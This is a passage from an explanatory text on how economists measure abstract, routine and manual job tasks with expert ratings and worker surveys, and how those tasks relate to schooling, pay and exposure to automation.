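Mihaylov and Tijdens expected to misclassify some of the many tasks they sorted, and they discussed three kinds of mistake. They might put a routine task in the wrong routine category. Running a chemical plant from a computer terminal, for instance, could be mental or manual, and they chose mental. They might also confuse different kinds of non-routine work, especially in health care, where they classified giving injections as analytic but acupuncture as manual. Finally, they might mistake a routine task for a non-routine one, or the reverse. Selling was a hard case because vending machines and websites also sell things. They classified it as interpersonal because many customers still want advice from a person.

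To reduce the effect of classification errors, they calculated a version of RTI that adds an occupation's two routine shares and subtracts its three non-routine shares. It runs from −1 to 1. Confusing two routine categories, or two non-routine ones, doesn't change the result, but mistaking a routine task for a non-routine one does. In an occupation with eight tasks, each in one category, one such mistake changes RTI by 0.25.

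This doesn't much help someone who wants to measure abstract work. If giving injections is counted as abstract but should be manual, a medical assistant's abstract share is too high, even though the RTI is the same either way. A low RTI can also reflect manual work, as with the waiter. Cleaners, laborers and others in elementary jobs have the lowest average RTI after managers and professionals.

### Schooling inside the score

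GED-MATH is a rating of the mathematics education a job requires. So when economists use it to measure abstract work and find that abstract jobs employ more graduates, that finding partly follows from their choice of measure.

The abstract-task score is only partly linked to schooling. GED-MATH describes the job, whatever degree the worker holds. DCP doesn't measure schooling, so a fishing captain without a degree can score high on it. Repeating an analysis with DCP alone can show how much GED-MATH matters.

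Using more detailed measures, the economist Scotese finds abstract tasks across a wide range of occupations, with college graduates more likely to do some and non-graduates more likely to do others. A measure that mostly covers mathematics and management could therefore miss abstract work that people without degrees do, and exaggerate how much more abstract work graduates do.

Counting tasks reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Mihaylov and Tijdens classified running machinery from a control room as mental work partly because ISCO-08 puts control-room technicians at a higher skill level than other machine operators.

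### Which scales, and how good are they?

The scales also don't clearly separate routine from abstract work. Calculation is a standard example of a routine task, but a job that involves computing interest and discounts gets a middling GED-MATH rating, which raises its abstract score. The handbook's examples for STS include calculating latitude and longitude with navigation aids, so quantitative work can also raise a job's routine score.

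O*NET has a similar problem. Acemoglu and Autor measured routine mental work by how important it is to repeat the same tasks and be accurate, and by how little freedom workers have to set their own tasks and priorities. Mihaylov and Tijdens found that, of the dental hygienists who responded to O*NET, 99 percent called repetition very or extremely important, and 98 percent said the same of accuracy. Hygienists may repeat the same tasks all day, but that doesn't mean a programmer could write rules for cleaning teeth.

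Other economists choose different scales. Deming (2015), in a paper on social skills, measured routine work by averaging two O*NET questions, one about repetition and one about how automated the job is. Goos, Manning and Salomons, who study polarization in Europe, first built their measures from 96 O*NET scales, then replaced them in the published version with a single index based on the 2003 DOT scales. Mihaylov and Tijdens found nearly as many ways of measuring tasks with O*NET as there were papers. This freedom is a problem because researchers can settle, even unintentionally, on the scales that give the answer they expect.

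Some scales are also hard to answer sensibly. Autor's example is "systems evaluation", which O*NET asked people to rate using sample tasks as a guide. Understanding why a client is unhappy with a product was level 4, and evaluating the performance of a computer system was level 6. It is hard to see why the second needs more systems evaluation. Autor called himself "at best only moderately comfortable" with task measures from either database, though he had found them powerful proxies.

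Old ratings are another weakness. The Labor Department last revised the DOT in 1991. It updates O*NET every quarter, but refreshing so many occupations and scales often would be very expensive. In *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) complain that the data are updated infrequently and come from small survey samples. They instead built software that extracts tasks, skills and wages from more than 155 million online job advertisements. Advertisements are more current, but they describe what employers ask for, which may differ from what workers do.

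### Do different measures agree?

Defenders of these scores usually argue that different scales rank occupations similarly. *Evolving Occupational Structure* (2017), for example, measured tasks by the words in newspaper job advertisements and found that the results correlated with O*NET's ratings across occupations. Mihaylov and Tijdens compared their task shares with Acemoglu and Autor's scores for 426 occupations.

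| Kind of task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Analytic | 0.70 |
| Interpersonal | 0.48 |
| Routine, mental | 0.41 |
| Routine, physical | 0.60 |
| Manual | 0.55 |

The agreement is good for analytic tasks, considering how differently the two pairs of economists worked, but much weaker for interpersonal tasks. The interpersonal shares correlated almost as well with Acemoglu and Autor's analytic scores (0.41) as with their interpersonal ones (0.48), so at least one of the two measures does not separate the two kinds of abstract work well. Some of the disagreement comes from converting American occupation codes into international ones, so the true agreement is probably somewhat better.

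Scores that produce similar rankings can still lead to different conclusions. Autor and colleagues had found that industries that adopted computers faster also shifted faster toward interpersonal tasks in the 1980s and 1990s. When they repeated the test with scores that each combined four DOT scales instead of one, the link remained but was about 40 percent weaker in the 1980s and a third weaker in the 1990s.

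The results for the 1960s changed more. With DCP alone, the industries that later adopted computers fastest had not clearly moved toward interpersonal tasks faster than others in that decade, which suggested that computers caused the later shift. With the broader score, those industries had moved faster, and by about as much as in the 1980s and 1990s. That makes it harder to attribute the whole shift to computers, since part of it may have continued a trend that began before they spread.

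## Expert ratings: abstract tasks by occupation, education and average pay

Occupations with the most abstract work generally pay the most and employ the most graduates. On Acemoglu and Autor's scale, professional, managerial and technical occupations average 1.22 standard deviations above the mean for abstract tasks, while service occupations, such as cleaning and waiting tables, average 0.67 standard deviations below it. If the scores followed a bell curve, the professional, managerial and technical average would be higher than about 89 percent of scores, and the service average would be higher than about 25 percent.

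Between those two groups the ranking is less tidy, and some of it depends on what the scales measure.

### Why a workshop can outscore an office

Autor and Dorn sorted American workers into six groups and compared each group's average rating with the average for all occupations.

| Occupation group | Abstract | Routine | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals, technicians, finance and public safety | Above | Below | Below |
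| Production and craft | Above | Above | Below |
| Transport, construction, mechanics, mining and farming | Below | Above | Above |
| Machine operators and assemblers | Below | Above | Above |
| Clerical and retail sales | Below | Above | Below |
| Services | Below | Below | Above |

In 2005 the mean log hourly wage was 3.14 for the managers and professionals and 2.26 for the service workers. Converted back from logs, that is about $23.10 and $9.60 an hour, or 2.4 times as much for the managers and professionals. (Averaging logs gives very high earners less weight, so ordinary averages would be higher.)

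Production and craft workers score above average for abstract tasks, while clerks and shop assistants score below. This is probably because Autor and Dorn's abstract score covers only mathematics and responsibility for directing and planning. A toolmaker who calculates angles scores well on mathematics, and a foreman scores well on directing and planning. A clerk who spends the day calming angry customers may score badly on both.

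More recent figures support part of this explanation. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers about what their jobs require. The table gives percentages of workers in 2023, from the bureau's *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024).

| Occupation group | Must supervise others | Need more than basic people skills |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 21.5 | 92.1 |
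| Construction and extraction | 19.1 | 35.0 |
| Production | 11.7 | 25.4 |
| Office and administrative support | 8.6 | 68.1 |
| All workers | 16.7 | 61.4 |

Production workers supervise others more often than office workers do, but far fewer of them need more than basic people skills. A rating of direction and planning therefore favors production workers, while a rating of how people deal with one another would favor office workers. Production workers still supervise less often than the average worker, so supervision can't fully explain an above-average abstract score. If they have one, the mathematics rating probably accounts for much of it. The bureau's production group also includes machine operators, whom Autor and Dorn counted separately and who scored below average.

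Clerical work is therefore low in the kinds of abstract task that Autor and Dorn measured, but it may still involve a good deal of persuasion and tact.

### Abstract tasks as a share of the job

Counting tasks gives a sharper contrast between groups. Mihaylov and Tijdens averaged their task shares within each of the nine major groups of the international occupational classification, giving more weight to occupations that employed more people in the Netherlands in 2017.

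Abstract tasks make up over 95 percent of the tasks listed for managers. About 3 percent are routine mental tasks, and 2 percent are manual tasks, which come from only two occupations, restaurant managers and traditional village chiefs. Professionals, such as engineers, doctors and teachers, have nearly as large an abstract share but a different mix of abstract tasks. Nearly 60 percent of their tasks are analytic and nearly 35 percent are interpersonal.

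The abstract share is much lower in most other groups. Over 70 percent of clerical workers' tasks are routine mental ones, so fewer than 30 percent can be abstract. For plant and machine operators, more than 55 percent of tasks are routine physical ones and about 29 percent are manual, which leaves at most 16 percent for abstract work. In elementary jobs, such as cleaning and laboring, nearly 90 percent of tasks are manual. Manual tasks are also the largest category for service and sales workers, farmers and craft workers.

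Technicians and associate professionals, a group that includes laboratory technicians and sales representatives, fall in between. Mihaylov and Tijdens put this group's analytic and interpersonal tasks at "over 30 percent" and its routine mental tasks at nearly 30 percent. The abstract share is above 60 percent if the first figure applies to analytic and interpersonal tasks separately, but about half that if it covers both together.

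The two pairs of economists rate some occupations very differently. Autor and Dorn put public safety workers in the same group as managers and professionals. Mihaylov and Tijdens classified every task on the police officers' list as manual, so police have an abstract share of zero, the same as bricklayers and kitchen helpers. That is hard to accept for a job that involves questioning witnesses and deciding whether to arrest someone. Craft work is above average for abstract tasks in Autor and Dorn's ratings but mostly manual in Mihaylov and Tijdens's task count, partly because the international craft group includes the building trades, which Autor and Dorn put with transport and farming.

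### Pay and schooling by group

Because no single source gives abstract tasks, pay and schooling for the same groups, the table combines Mihaylov and Tijdens's shares of abstract tasks with American pay and schooling for the closest groups or occupations. Pay figures are for May 2025, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), except the figure for production workers, which is for May 2024.

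| Group in the task count | Abstract share of listed tasks | Closest US group or occupation, with mean annual pay | Typical schooling required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Over 95% | Management: $145,260 | Usually a bachelor's degree |
| Professionals | Nearly 95% | Healthcare practitioners: $108,700; business and financial: $95,230; education and library: $67,540 | Usually a bachelor's degree or more |
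| Craft workers | Not the largest part; mostly manual | Construction and extraction: $65,360 | High-school diploma in 47% of jobs |
| Plant and machine operators | At most 16% | Production: $50,090 | High-school diploma in 56% of jobs |
| Clerical workers | Under 30% | Customer service representatives: $46,590 | High-school diploma in 76% of office jobs |
| Elementary jobs | Little more than 10% at most | Fast food and counter workers: $32,150 | Usually none; a diploma in 21% of food service jobs |

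The matches are loose. The American healthcare group includes technicians as well as doctors, and the education group includes teaching assistants. Customer service representatives and fast food workers are single occupations used to represent much larger groups.

Pay rises with the share of abstract tasks at the top and bottom of the table, but not in the middle. Teaching is one of the more abstract kinds of work, but education workers earn only about 3 percent more than construction workers and less than the $69,770 average for all American employees. Clerical workers may do more abstract tasks than machine operators, yet customer service representatives earn less on average than production workers.

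The pay figures leave out self-employed people, overtime and year-end bonuses, so they probably understate what executives earn. A small number of very high salaries also raises the average. The mean hourly wage for all employees is $33.54, but the median is $24.51, or about $51,000 over a full-time year of 2,080 hours. Production workers and customer service representatives therefore earn fairly typical pay, even though both are well below the mean.

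The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the need for a bachelor's degree in two ways. Its survey of employers, which asks about the minimum schooling for particular jobs, put the share of jobs that require a bachelor's degree at 17.7 percent in 2025. *Employment and Typical Entry-Level Education* reports that 25.0 percent of employment in 2024 was in occupations that typically need one. For that figure, the bureau's economists give each occupation a single category, based on the path that most workers need to enter it, according to the bureau's *Education and training data*.

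If 60 of the 100 jobs in an occupation required a degree and the other 40 required only a diploma, the survey would count 60 degree jobs, while the single-category method would count all 100. In occupations where fewer than half the jobs need a degree, the single-category method would count none, so it can overcount or undercount degree jobs. Jobs that need no formal schooling make up 32.5 percent of jobs in the survey and 23.7 percent by the single-category method.

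The bureau's *Projected job openings in occupations typically requiring a bachelor's degree, 2024–34* (2026) reports that most occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree paid more than the overall median of $49,500 in 2024. Human resources specialists, for example, earned $72,910.

### Why the three kinds of task follow schooling differently

Acemoglu and Autor also averaged the scores by workers' education. Abstract intensity rises with education and manual intensity falls. Routine mental work is highest in the middle, among people who finished high school or started college without getting a degree.

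These averages depend entirely on which occupations people are in. Suppose an economy has only two occupations, with abstract scores of 1 and −0.5. If 70% of graduates work in the more abstract occupation, graduates average 0.55. If only 20% of non-graduates do, they average −0.2. The gap of 0.75 comes from who gets which job, and would be the same even if graduates and non-graduates in each occupation did identical work. If graduates get the more abstract assignments within an occupation, occupation-level ratings understate the gap.

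Graduates probably end up in abstract occupations partly because much abstract work, such as engineering, needs knowledge that people learn at college. Employers also use degrees to choose among applicants, even where the work doesn't need one, and some professions legally require a degree. Part of the link between education and abstract tasks comes from how the tasks are rated, since the mathematics scale directly measures a kind of schooling.

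Many manual jobs pay little partly because almost anyone can learn them within a month, so they don't require the scarce expertise that employers pay extra for. In *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (November 2024), the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the minimum time people need to prepare for a job, including education, training and earlier experience. In food service, 74 percent of workers have jobs that take a month or less to prepare for, compared with 71 percent in transportation and material moving and under 1 percent in architecture and engineering.

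Some manual work takes much longer to learn. Only about 17 percent of installation, maintenance and repair workers have jobs that take a month or less to prepare for, half the share of office workers who do. Far fewer people can do this work than can wash dishes, though it may be just as physical.

Routine mental work is in the middle because it requires some schooling but seldom a degree. A payroll clerk, for example, has to read, calculate and keep accurate records. Someone who left school early may not qualify, while a college graduate usually has better-paid options. The requirements survey shows the same peak in the middle. In 2023 a high-school diploma was the minimum for 75.6 percent of office workers, but for only 21.2 percent of food service workers, whose jobs mostly require less, and 21.1 percent of healthcare practitioners, whose jobs mostly require more.

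The link between abstract work and pay is harder to interpret. Managers may earn more because employers value abstract tasks, because managers have more schooling, or because people with other advantages get promoted. Any of these would produce the same group averages. Some surveys make it possible to compare workers who have the same job title but do different tasks, which separates the explanations better.

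### What the group averages hide

Pay varies widely within each of the American groups. The figures below are mean annual pay for some of the lowest- and highest-paid occupations in four of these groups. They are for 2025, except those for production, which are for 2024.

| Group | Near or at the bottom | At the top |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | Dietetic technicians, $40,630 | Pediatric surgeons, $502,050 |
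| Education and library | Teaching assistants, $38,290 | College teachers of health specialties, $147,570 |
| Construction and extraction | Painters' and plasterers' helpers, $42,440 | Elevator installers and repairers, $109,820 |
| Production | Textile pressers, $33,370 | Nuclear reactor operators, $122,830 |

Elevator installers earn slightly more than the average healthcare practitioner. Reactor operators earn still more, although Mihaylov and Tijdens would count much of the operators' control-room work as routine. At the low-paid end of the management group, people who run preschools and daycare centers earn an average of $64,800, less than the mean for all employees.

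Teaching assistants and elementary school teachers are the two largest education occupations, with about 1.4 million workers each. The teachers earn $72,650 on average and the assistants $38,290, so the education average of $67,540 describes neither group well. Hiring more assistants would lower that average even if nobody's pay changed.

Task content also varies within occupational groups. In the task count, managers and farmers are among the most uniform groups, while craft workers and machine operators vary most in how routine their work is. In the craft group, about 94 percent of building trades tasks are non-routine, but routine and non-routine tasks are almost equally common in food processing, woodworking and clothing. Machine operators include drivers, whose work is mostly non-routine, and people who run stationary machines, whose work is largely routine.

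Abstract tasks are also spread unevenly across individual occupations. Of the 427 that Mihaylov and Tijdens studied, 184 have no analytic tasks and 167 have no interpersonal ones. Every task listed for telecommunications engineering technicians is analytic. Driving instructors are the only occupation whose tasks are all interpersonal, because they all consist of teaching and advising learners. Neither of these two occupations is managerial or professional. Air traffic controllers, actors and sales representatives are also among the 15 most interpersonal occupations.

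A group average can misrepresent one person's work. A driving instructor grouped with mostly manual service workers would appear to do little abstract work. Averaging by occupation corrects that error, but it would still make a secretary without a degree appear to do as much abstract work as a secretary with one.

### Who is exposed to machines that only follow rules

If machines can do only work that a programmer can spell out in advance, a job's exposure to automation depends on how much of it is routine. By that measure, exposure is low in the best-paid jobs, high in the middle of the pay ranking and low again at the bottom. Routine tasks make up about 3 percent of managers' work and over 70 percent of clerical work. Routine physical tasks alone make up more than 55 percent of machine operators' work. In elementary jobs, routine tasks can be little more than 10 percent of the work, and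 manual tasks make up nearly all the rest.

Most workers in the middle have a high-school education and ordinary pay. Many of them work in office and administrative support, which was the largest major occupation group in the United States in May 2024, with 11.8 percent of employment. Production workers averaged $50,090 that year, almost the same as the median for all occupations.

A low abstract score therefore doesn't show that someone is exposed to this kind of machine. Cleaners and data entry clerks both do little abstract work, but all five tasks on the data entry clerks' list are routine mental ones, while cleaning is mostly manual. Manual tasks protect cleaners from these machines, as abstract tasks protect managers, but cleaners earn much less.

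To estimate how many jobs might be at high risk of automation, Mihaylov and Tijdens counted the occupations in which at least 70 percent of tasks were routine. These made up about 16 percent of the 427 occupations and roughly 11 percent of Dutch employment. Only 27 occupations consisted entirely of routine tasks, 155 had no routine tasks, and the rest had a mix of routine and non-routine tasks.

The 70 percent cutoff comes from Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers who applied it to the estimated probability that an occupation could be automated. As a cutoff for a job's share of routine tasks, it is arbitrary. An occupation with seven routine tasks out of ten counts as high risk, but one with six doesn't. The estimate also doesn't isolate the jobs at risk from machines that only follow written rules, because Mihaylov and Tijdens used a broader definition of routine work.

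Men and women with middling pay are exposed to automation through different jobs. Acemoglu and Autor found that routine mental work was more common among women, who held most administrative support jobs, and routine physical work was more common among men, who held most factory jobs. Office software and factory robots could therefore affect very different workers, even though the two groups have similar pay and schooling.

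## Worker surveys: abstract tasks and pay inside the same occupation

Expert ratings give every secretary the same abstract score, even if their daily work differs. Researchers have to ask workers what they do to measure how much work varies within an occupation. In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) used the Princeton Data Improvement Initiative, a representative survey of Americans that included questions about what they did at work.

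The survey covered 2,500 people. Autor and Handel analyzed the 1,333 who were employees aged 18 to 64, had answered the questions about tasks, schooling and pay, and shared an occupation with at least one other person in the sample. They worked in 241 detailed occupations, so each occupation had only five or six people on average.

### Pages, equations, problems and subordinates

The abstract scale combines the answers to four questions:

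- How long is the longest document you typically read for your job?
- How often do you use high-school mathematics or above, such as algebra, geometry or statistics?
- How often do you face problems that take at least 30 minutes to solve well?
- How much of your workday do you spend managing or supervising others?

Autor and Handel combined the four answers with principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. Here it captures 41 percent. The rest is lost because the correlations between the four activities are weak, from 0.12 to 0.24. Someone who reads long documents, for example, is only slightly more likely than average to supervise anyone. As with the expert ratings, two people can get the same abstract score from different combinations of activities.

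The abstract scale also leaves out persuasion. Contact with customers counts only toward the routine scale, where having none raises the score. A salesperson who spends all day persuading people therefore scores no higher on the abstract scale for doing so.

The answers show how common these activities are, which a rating out of 10 does not. The table gives percentages of workers, except in the last column, which gives the average on the abstract scale. Across all workers, that scale has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

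| Schooling | Solve long problems daily | Use higher mathematics at least weekly | Read documents of six or more pages | Supervise for half the day or more | Abstract score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not finish high school | 31 | 19 | 21 | 31 | −0.49 |
| High school only | 27 | 22 | 21 | 18 | −0.38 |
| Some college | 44 | 23 | 32 | 29 | −0.03 |
| College degree or more | 59 | 29 | 61 | 39 | 0.49 |
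| All workers | 43 | 24 | 37 | 29 | 0.00 |

College graduates are almost three times as likely as high-school graduates to read long documents at work, but only about a third more likely to use algebra or more advanced math. Most college graduates use such math less than once a week.

Two larger surveys cast more doubt on treating mathematics as graduates' work. The National Longitudinal Surveys of Youth, run by the US government, have followed one generation of Americans since 1979 and another since 1997. Between 2016 and 2018, interviewers asked members of both generations seven similar questions about tasks. In the older generation, then in their fifties, 28 percent of employees with a bachelor's degree used higher mathematics at least weekly, against 15 percent of those who had stopped at high school. In the younger generation, then in their thirties, 30 percent of those with a bachelor's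 degree did so, against 37 percent of those who had stopped at high school. The last figure is imprecise because few of the younger group had stopped at high school, but college graduates clearly had no large lead. An abstract score that relies on mathematics, as Autor and Dorn's partly does, may therefore measure something other than the tasks that graduates do more often.

### Builders and mechanics near the top

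In Autor and Handel's data, managers have the highest abstract scores and service workers the lowest, as the expert ratings would suggest, but the group that ranks third is surprising.

| Occupation group | Solve long problems daily (percent) | Use higher mathematics at least weekly (percent) | Read documents of six or more pages (percent) | Abstract score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 72 | 36 | 58 | 0.80 |
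| Professionals | 59 | 28 | 59 | 0.44 |
| Construction and repair | 52 | 43 | 35 | 0.34 |
| Technical and sales | 33 | 22 | 30 | −0.12 |
| Production | 34 | 34 | 14 | −0.21 |
| Clerical | 35 | 18 | 27 | −0.34 |
| Transport | 16 | 28 | 17 | −0.52 |
| Service | 27 | 8 | 27 | −0.57 |

Construction and repair workers score nearly as high as professionals, although Autor and Dorn's expert ratings put construction workers and mechanics below average for abstract tasks. Construction and repair workers use higher mathematics more often than any other group, and about half solve a long problem every day. A mechanic who spends an hour working out why an engine stalls is doing analytic work, even if much of it is manual.

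The group had only about 100 people, but the longitudinal surveys support the result. Construction and repair workers in both generations were about as likely as professionals to solve long problems at least weekly. In the younger generation, 51 percent of them used higher mathematics that often, compared with 31 percent of professionals. Many of these workers have no degree, and a good deal of abstract work happens outside offices.

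### The same title, different work

Workers differ widely even within the groups in the detailed figures. Among clerical workers, 35 percent solve long problems daily and 33 percent do so less than once a week. The standard deviation of their abstract scores is 0.88, not far below the workforce-wide figure of 1.

Clerical work is a broad category, so some of that spread comes from mixing different occupations. Autor and Handel therefore checked how well the 241 detailed occupations predict a person's abstract score, and found that occupation accounts for about 53 percent of the variation. That figure is too high, because with five or six people per occupation, the occupation averages partly reflect chance differences between individuals. The usual correction would lower it to about 43 percent, leaving more than half of the variation between people in the same occupation.

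In other surveys, too, most of the variation in abstract tasks is within occupations. In the longitudinal surveys, which have about 3,600 workers from each generation, detailed occupation explains between 13 and 32 percent of the variation in each of the four abstract activities, with the lowest share for mathematics. *Technology, Skills, and Globalisation* (Lewandowski, Park and colleagues, 2019) used a different survey of American adults and somewhat broader occupational categories, and found that 65 percent of the variation in analytic tasks was within occupations.

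Some of this variation is error, because people misremember or interpret the same question differently, and a single answer is especially unreliable. These figures are therefore an upper limit on how much the work itself differs. But the differences are related to pay, which they would not be if they were only error.

### Who gets the abstract work within an occupation

In Autor and Handel's survey, college graduates do more abstract work than high-school graduates mainly because their degrees get them into more abstract occupations. College graduates without a postgraduate degree score 0.71 standard deviations higher on abstract tasks than high-school graduates who are similar in experience, sex, ethnicity and language. Among people in the same detailed occupation, the gap is 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero in a survey of this size. For people with postgraduate education, the gap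 falls from 0.99 to 0.33 when they are compared with high-school graduates in the same occupation.

Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella (2020), in *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries*, repeated the analysis with about 64,000 workers in some 20 rich countries. They found that about a third of the gap between people with and without education beyond high school remained within occupations. They used only 113 occupation categories, so some of that third probably reflects differences between occupations that share a category.

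The surveys differ more on the gap between women and men. In Autor and Handel's data, American women score 0.31 standard deviations lower on abstract tasks than similar men, and almost all of that gap disappears within occupations. In the data that Agasisti and colleagues used, the gap is of similar size but hardly shrinks within occupations. The broader occupational categories may again be part of the reason, and so may the different questions, since their abstract scale includes persuading and negotiating. The American longitudinal surveys fall between the two. Women in them spent less time supervising than men, and the gap within detailed occupations was about half to two-thirds as large as the gap across all occupations.

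Within occupations, the clearest difference in abstract work is by language. About 5 percent of the people in Autor and Handel's sample chose to answer in Spanish. They did about 0.6 standard deviations less abstract work than English speakers of the same ethnicity and schooling in the same occupation. An occupational average would therefore overstate how much abstract work they do.

### How much more do people with abstract tasks earn?

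Autor and Handel then compared hourly pay. The table shows how much more people earn, on average, for each additional standard deviation of abstract tasks. Every row holds routine and manual tasks constant, and each adds something else to the comparison. The last column comes from Agasisti and colleagues' study.

| People compared | United States | OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | 22% | 21% |
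| Workers with similar schooling and other personal characteristics | 13% | 11% |
| Similar workers in the same occupation | 7% | 7% |

Most of the raw pay difference reflects who does abstract work and which occupations they are in. The remaining difference, 7 percent of pay, is roughly $1.35 an hour at the survey's typical wage of about $18.70.

The close match between the columns is partly luck, because the two scales measure different things. Agasisti and colleagues asked about persuading, negotiating, reading diagrams, using advanced mathematics and solving long problems, but left out supervision and long documents. Unlike Autor and Handel, they also had each person's score on a literacy test, which makes it less likely that people with more abstract tasks earn more only because they read better. In the strictest comparison, people who scored one standard deviation higher in literacy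 earned about 5 percent more, a smaller difference than the one for abstract tasks.

Workers' own answers also predict pay after Autor and Handel account for expert ratings from O*NET. The survey and O*NET broadly agree about which occupations are abstract, with a correlation of 0.65 between their average scores for each occupation. But among people with similar schooling and the same O*NET ratings, those who reported one standard deviation more abstract work earned about 8 percent more.

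Tasks explain much less of the variation in pay within occupations than between them. In the older generation of the longitudinal surveys, six measures of tasks account for 68 percent of the variation in average pay between occupations, but only 12 percent of the variation among people in the same occupation. In the younger generation the figures are 57 and 7 percent. Errors in people's answers probably lower the within-occupation figures, since these partly cancel out in an occupation's average, but most of the variation in pay within occupations still comes from things the task questions don't measure.

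Tasks also account for part of the pay gap between college and high-school graduates. In Autor and Handel's data, college graduates earn about 70 percent more than otherwise similar high-school graduates, but only about 40 percent more than those who also report similar tasks.

The extra pay for abstract tasks ranges from 2.5 percent per standard deviation in Sweden to 10 percent in Slovakia. Agasisti and colleagues found that it was larger in countries where incomes were more unequal and smaller where collective bargaining covered more workers. The link with inequality is partly arithmetic, since higher extra pay for abstract tasks itself makes incomes more unequal. With so few countries, the link with collective bargaining is suggestive at best.

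### Why the 7 percent is not the price of a task

Autor and Handel give two reasons not to conclude that a worker who took on one standard deviation more abstract work would get a 7 percent raise.

Schooling is an investment that a person makes once and keeps. Autor and Handel write in the 2009 version of their paper that workers can, by contrast, change their tasks "at will", and that they tend to move toward work that pays well for what they are good at. Tasks also come in bundles. A flight attendant has to calm nervous passengers and lift bags, and can't sell the first service to one airline and the second to another. An employer who values one part of the bundle may pay little for the rest.

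Their model puts this into an equation for the log wage of worker i in occupation j:

ln w_ij = a_j + λ_j1 φ_i1 + λ_j2 φ_i2 + … + μ_i

φ_i1 is how much of task 1 the worker can do in an hour, and λ_j1 is how much occupation j rewards it. a_j is the occupation's base pay, and μ_i covers everything else about the worker. Both a and λ differ between occupations, so no task has a single price. Each worker picks the occupation that offers her the most for her whole bundle.

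Autor and Handel use physical work to show how badly this can mislead. If physical work raises pay in every occupation, but raises it most where analytical work is worth least, a researcher may find that physical work lowers pay. A small example with invented numbers, in dollars rather than logs, shows how this happens.

Movers earn $11 an hour plus $1 for each unit of physical work, and nothing extra for analytical work. Engineers earn $4 for each unit of analytical work and $0.50 for each unit of physical work.

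| Worker | Physical units | Analytical units | Pay as a mover | Pay as an engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 1 | $13 | $5 |
| Ben | 4 | 3 | $15 | $14 |
| Cara | 2 | 5 | $13 | $21 |

Ann and Ben become movers, and Cara becomes an engineer. A researcher who sees only their tasks and their pay looks for one formula that fits all three, and finds one that fits perfectly:

pay = 13 − 1 × physical + 2 × analytical

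Each unit of physical work seems to lower a worker's pay by $1, although both occupations pay extra for it. The error arises because the formula gives analytical work the same value in both occupations. Ben does two more units of each kind of work than Ann and earns $2 more. The formula adds $4 for his extra analytical work, although a moving company pays nothing for it, so the formula has to subtract $2 for his extra physical work to reach his pay of $15. The value of $2 a unit for analytical work is also wrong, since movers get nothing for it and engineers get $4.

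In the real survey, people who did one standard deviation more physical work earned about 17 percent less, or 10 percent less when Autor and Handel compared similar people in the same occupation. That doesn't prove that employers pay less for physical effort, and the 7 percent figure for abstract tasks doesn't show what a particular worker would gain by doing more of them. Comparing people within occupations removes differences in base pay, but it still averages over occupations that reward abstract tasks differently. It also doesn't remove the effect of people choosing between employers and between jobs with the same title.

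### Do people really sort this way?

If workers choose occupations as the model assumes, one occupation can't offer both higher base pay and higher rewards for every task than another, because everyone would leave the worse one. So at least some of these parts of pay should be negatively related across occupations. Autor and Handel estimated base pay and task rewards separately for 91 occupations that had at least five workers each. Three of the six relationships they examined were negative, but the only clearly negative one was between base pay and the reward for manual tasks.

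This is weak support, because by their own calculation chance alone would produce at least one clear negative result about 14 percent of the time. The estimates for each occupation are also very rough, since they rest on about ten workers each. The reward for abstract tasks averaged 7 log points (about 7 percent), with a standard deviation of 47 log points between occupations, and much of that spread must be error.

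Both studies also tested whether people who are good at a task gather in occupations that reward it. If they do, the pay difference associated with doing more abstract tasks should be larger in occupations where workers do more abstract work on average. Autor and Handel found this pattern for routine tasks but not for abstract ones. Agasisti and colleagues, with nearly 50 times as many workers, found a small effect for abstract tasks. The pay difference associated with an extra standard deviation of abstract work was about 1.5 percentage points larger in an occupation whose average abstract score was one point higher. The larger study provides better evidence of sorting, but neither study followed people as they changed jobs, which would be a more direct test.

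### A manager in Peru and a manager in Norway

Most countries have nothing like O*NET, so economists often apply its ratings of American occupations to foreign workers. This assumes that an accountant in Ghana does the same tasks as one in Ohio. Lewandowski and colleagues tested the assumption with surveys from 47 countries.

The researchers first looked for survey questions that would reproduce the O*NET scores when Americans answered them. For analytic work, they chose solving problems, programming, and reading news and professional journals. For interpersonal work, they chose supervising and giving presentations. Workers scored higher on the routine measure for filling out forms, being unable to change the order of their tasks, and never giving presentations. The researchers then applied the same definitions everywhere and calculated routine task intensity, leaving out manual tasks because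 the surveys had only one usable question about them.

Managers, professionals and technicians do more routine work, relative to abstract work, in poorer countries than in richer ones. In other occupations, this routine intensity does not fall steadily as countries get richer. The American O*NET scores understate the differences between countries in the skilled occupations, where routine intensity varies about twice as much in the workers' answers as in those scores.

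The O*NET ratings fit worst in the poorest countries. There, the ranking of occupations by routine intensity has a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 with the American ranking, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 in the richest countries. One cause is that O*NET rates street sellers' work as highly interpersonal, and street sellers are numerous in countries such as Bolivia and Ghana. Under the American scores, clerks, sellers and service workers there appear to do less routine work than managers and professionals, which is hard to believe and doesn't show up in the workers' own answers.

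Lewandowski and colleagues link the differences among skilled workers mainly to computer use, education and literacy. An office with few computers may need a professional to do calculations and paperwork that software does elsewhere. These are correlations from a single point in time, and abstract work may lead firms to buy computers. The surveys in most of the poorer countries covered only cities, so they provide little evidence about rural work.

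American ratings would make a manager in Peru look only as exposed to machines that follow written rules as a manager in the United States. That estimate is probably too low, because the Peruvian manager probably does more work that such machines could take over.

### "Repetitive" is not "routine"

Self-reports work best when people can answer from plain facts, such as the number of pages they read. They work badly for routine tasks. Autor and Handel's routine scale was based mainly on how much of the workday people said they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Economists want to know whether a programmer could write complete rules for the work, but few people would take "repetitive" to mean that.

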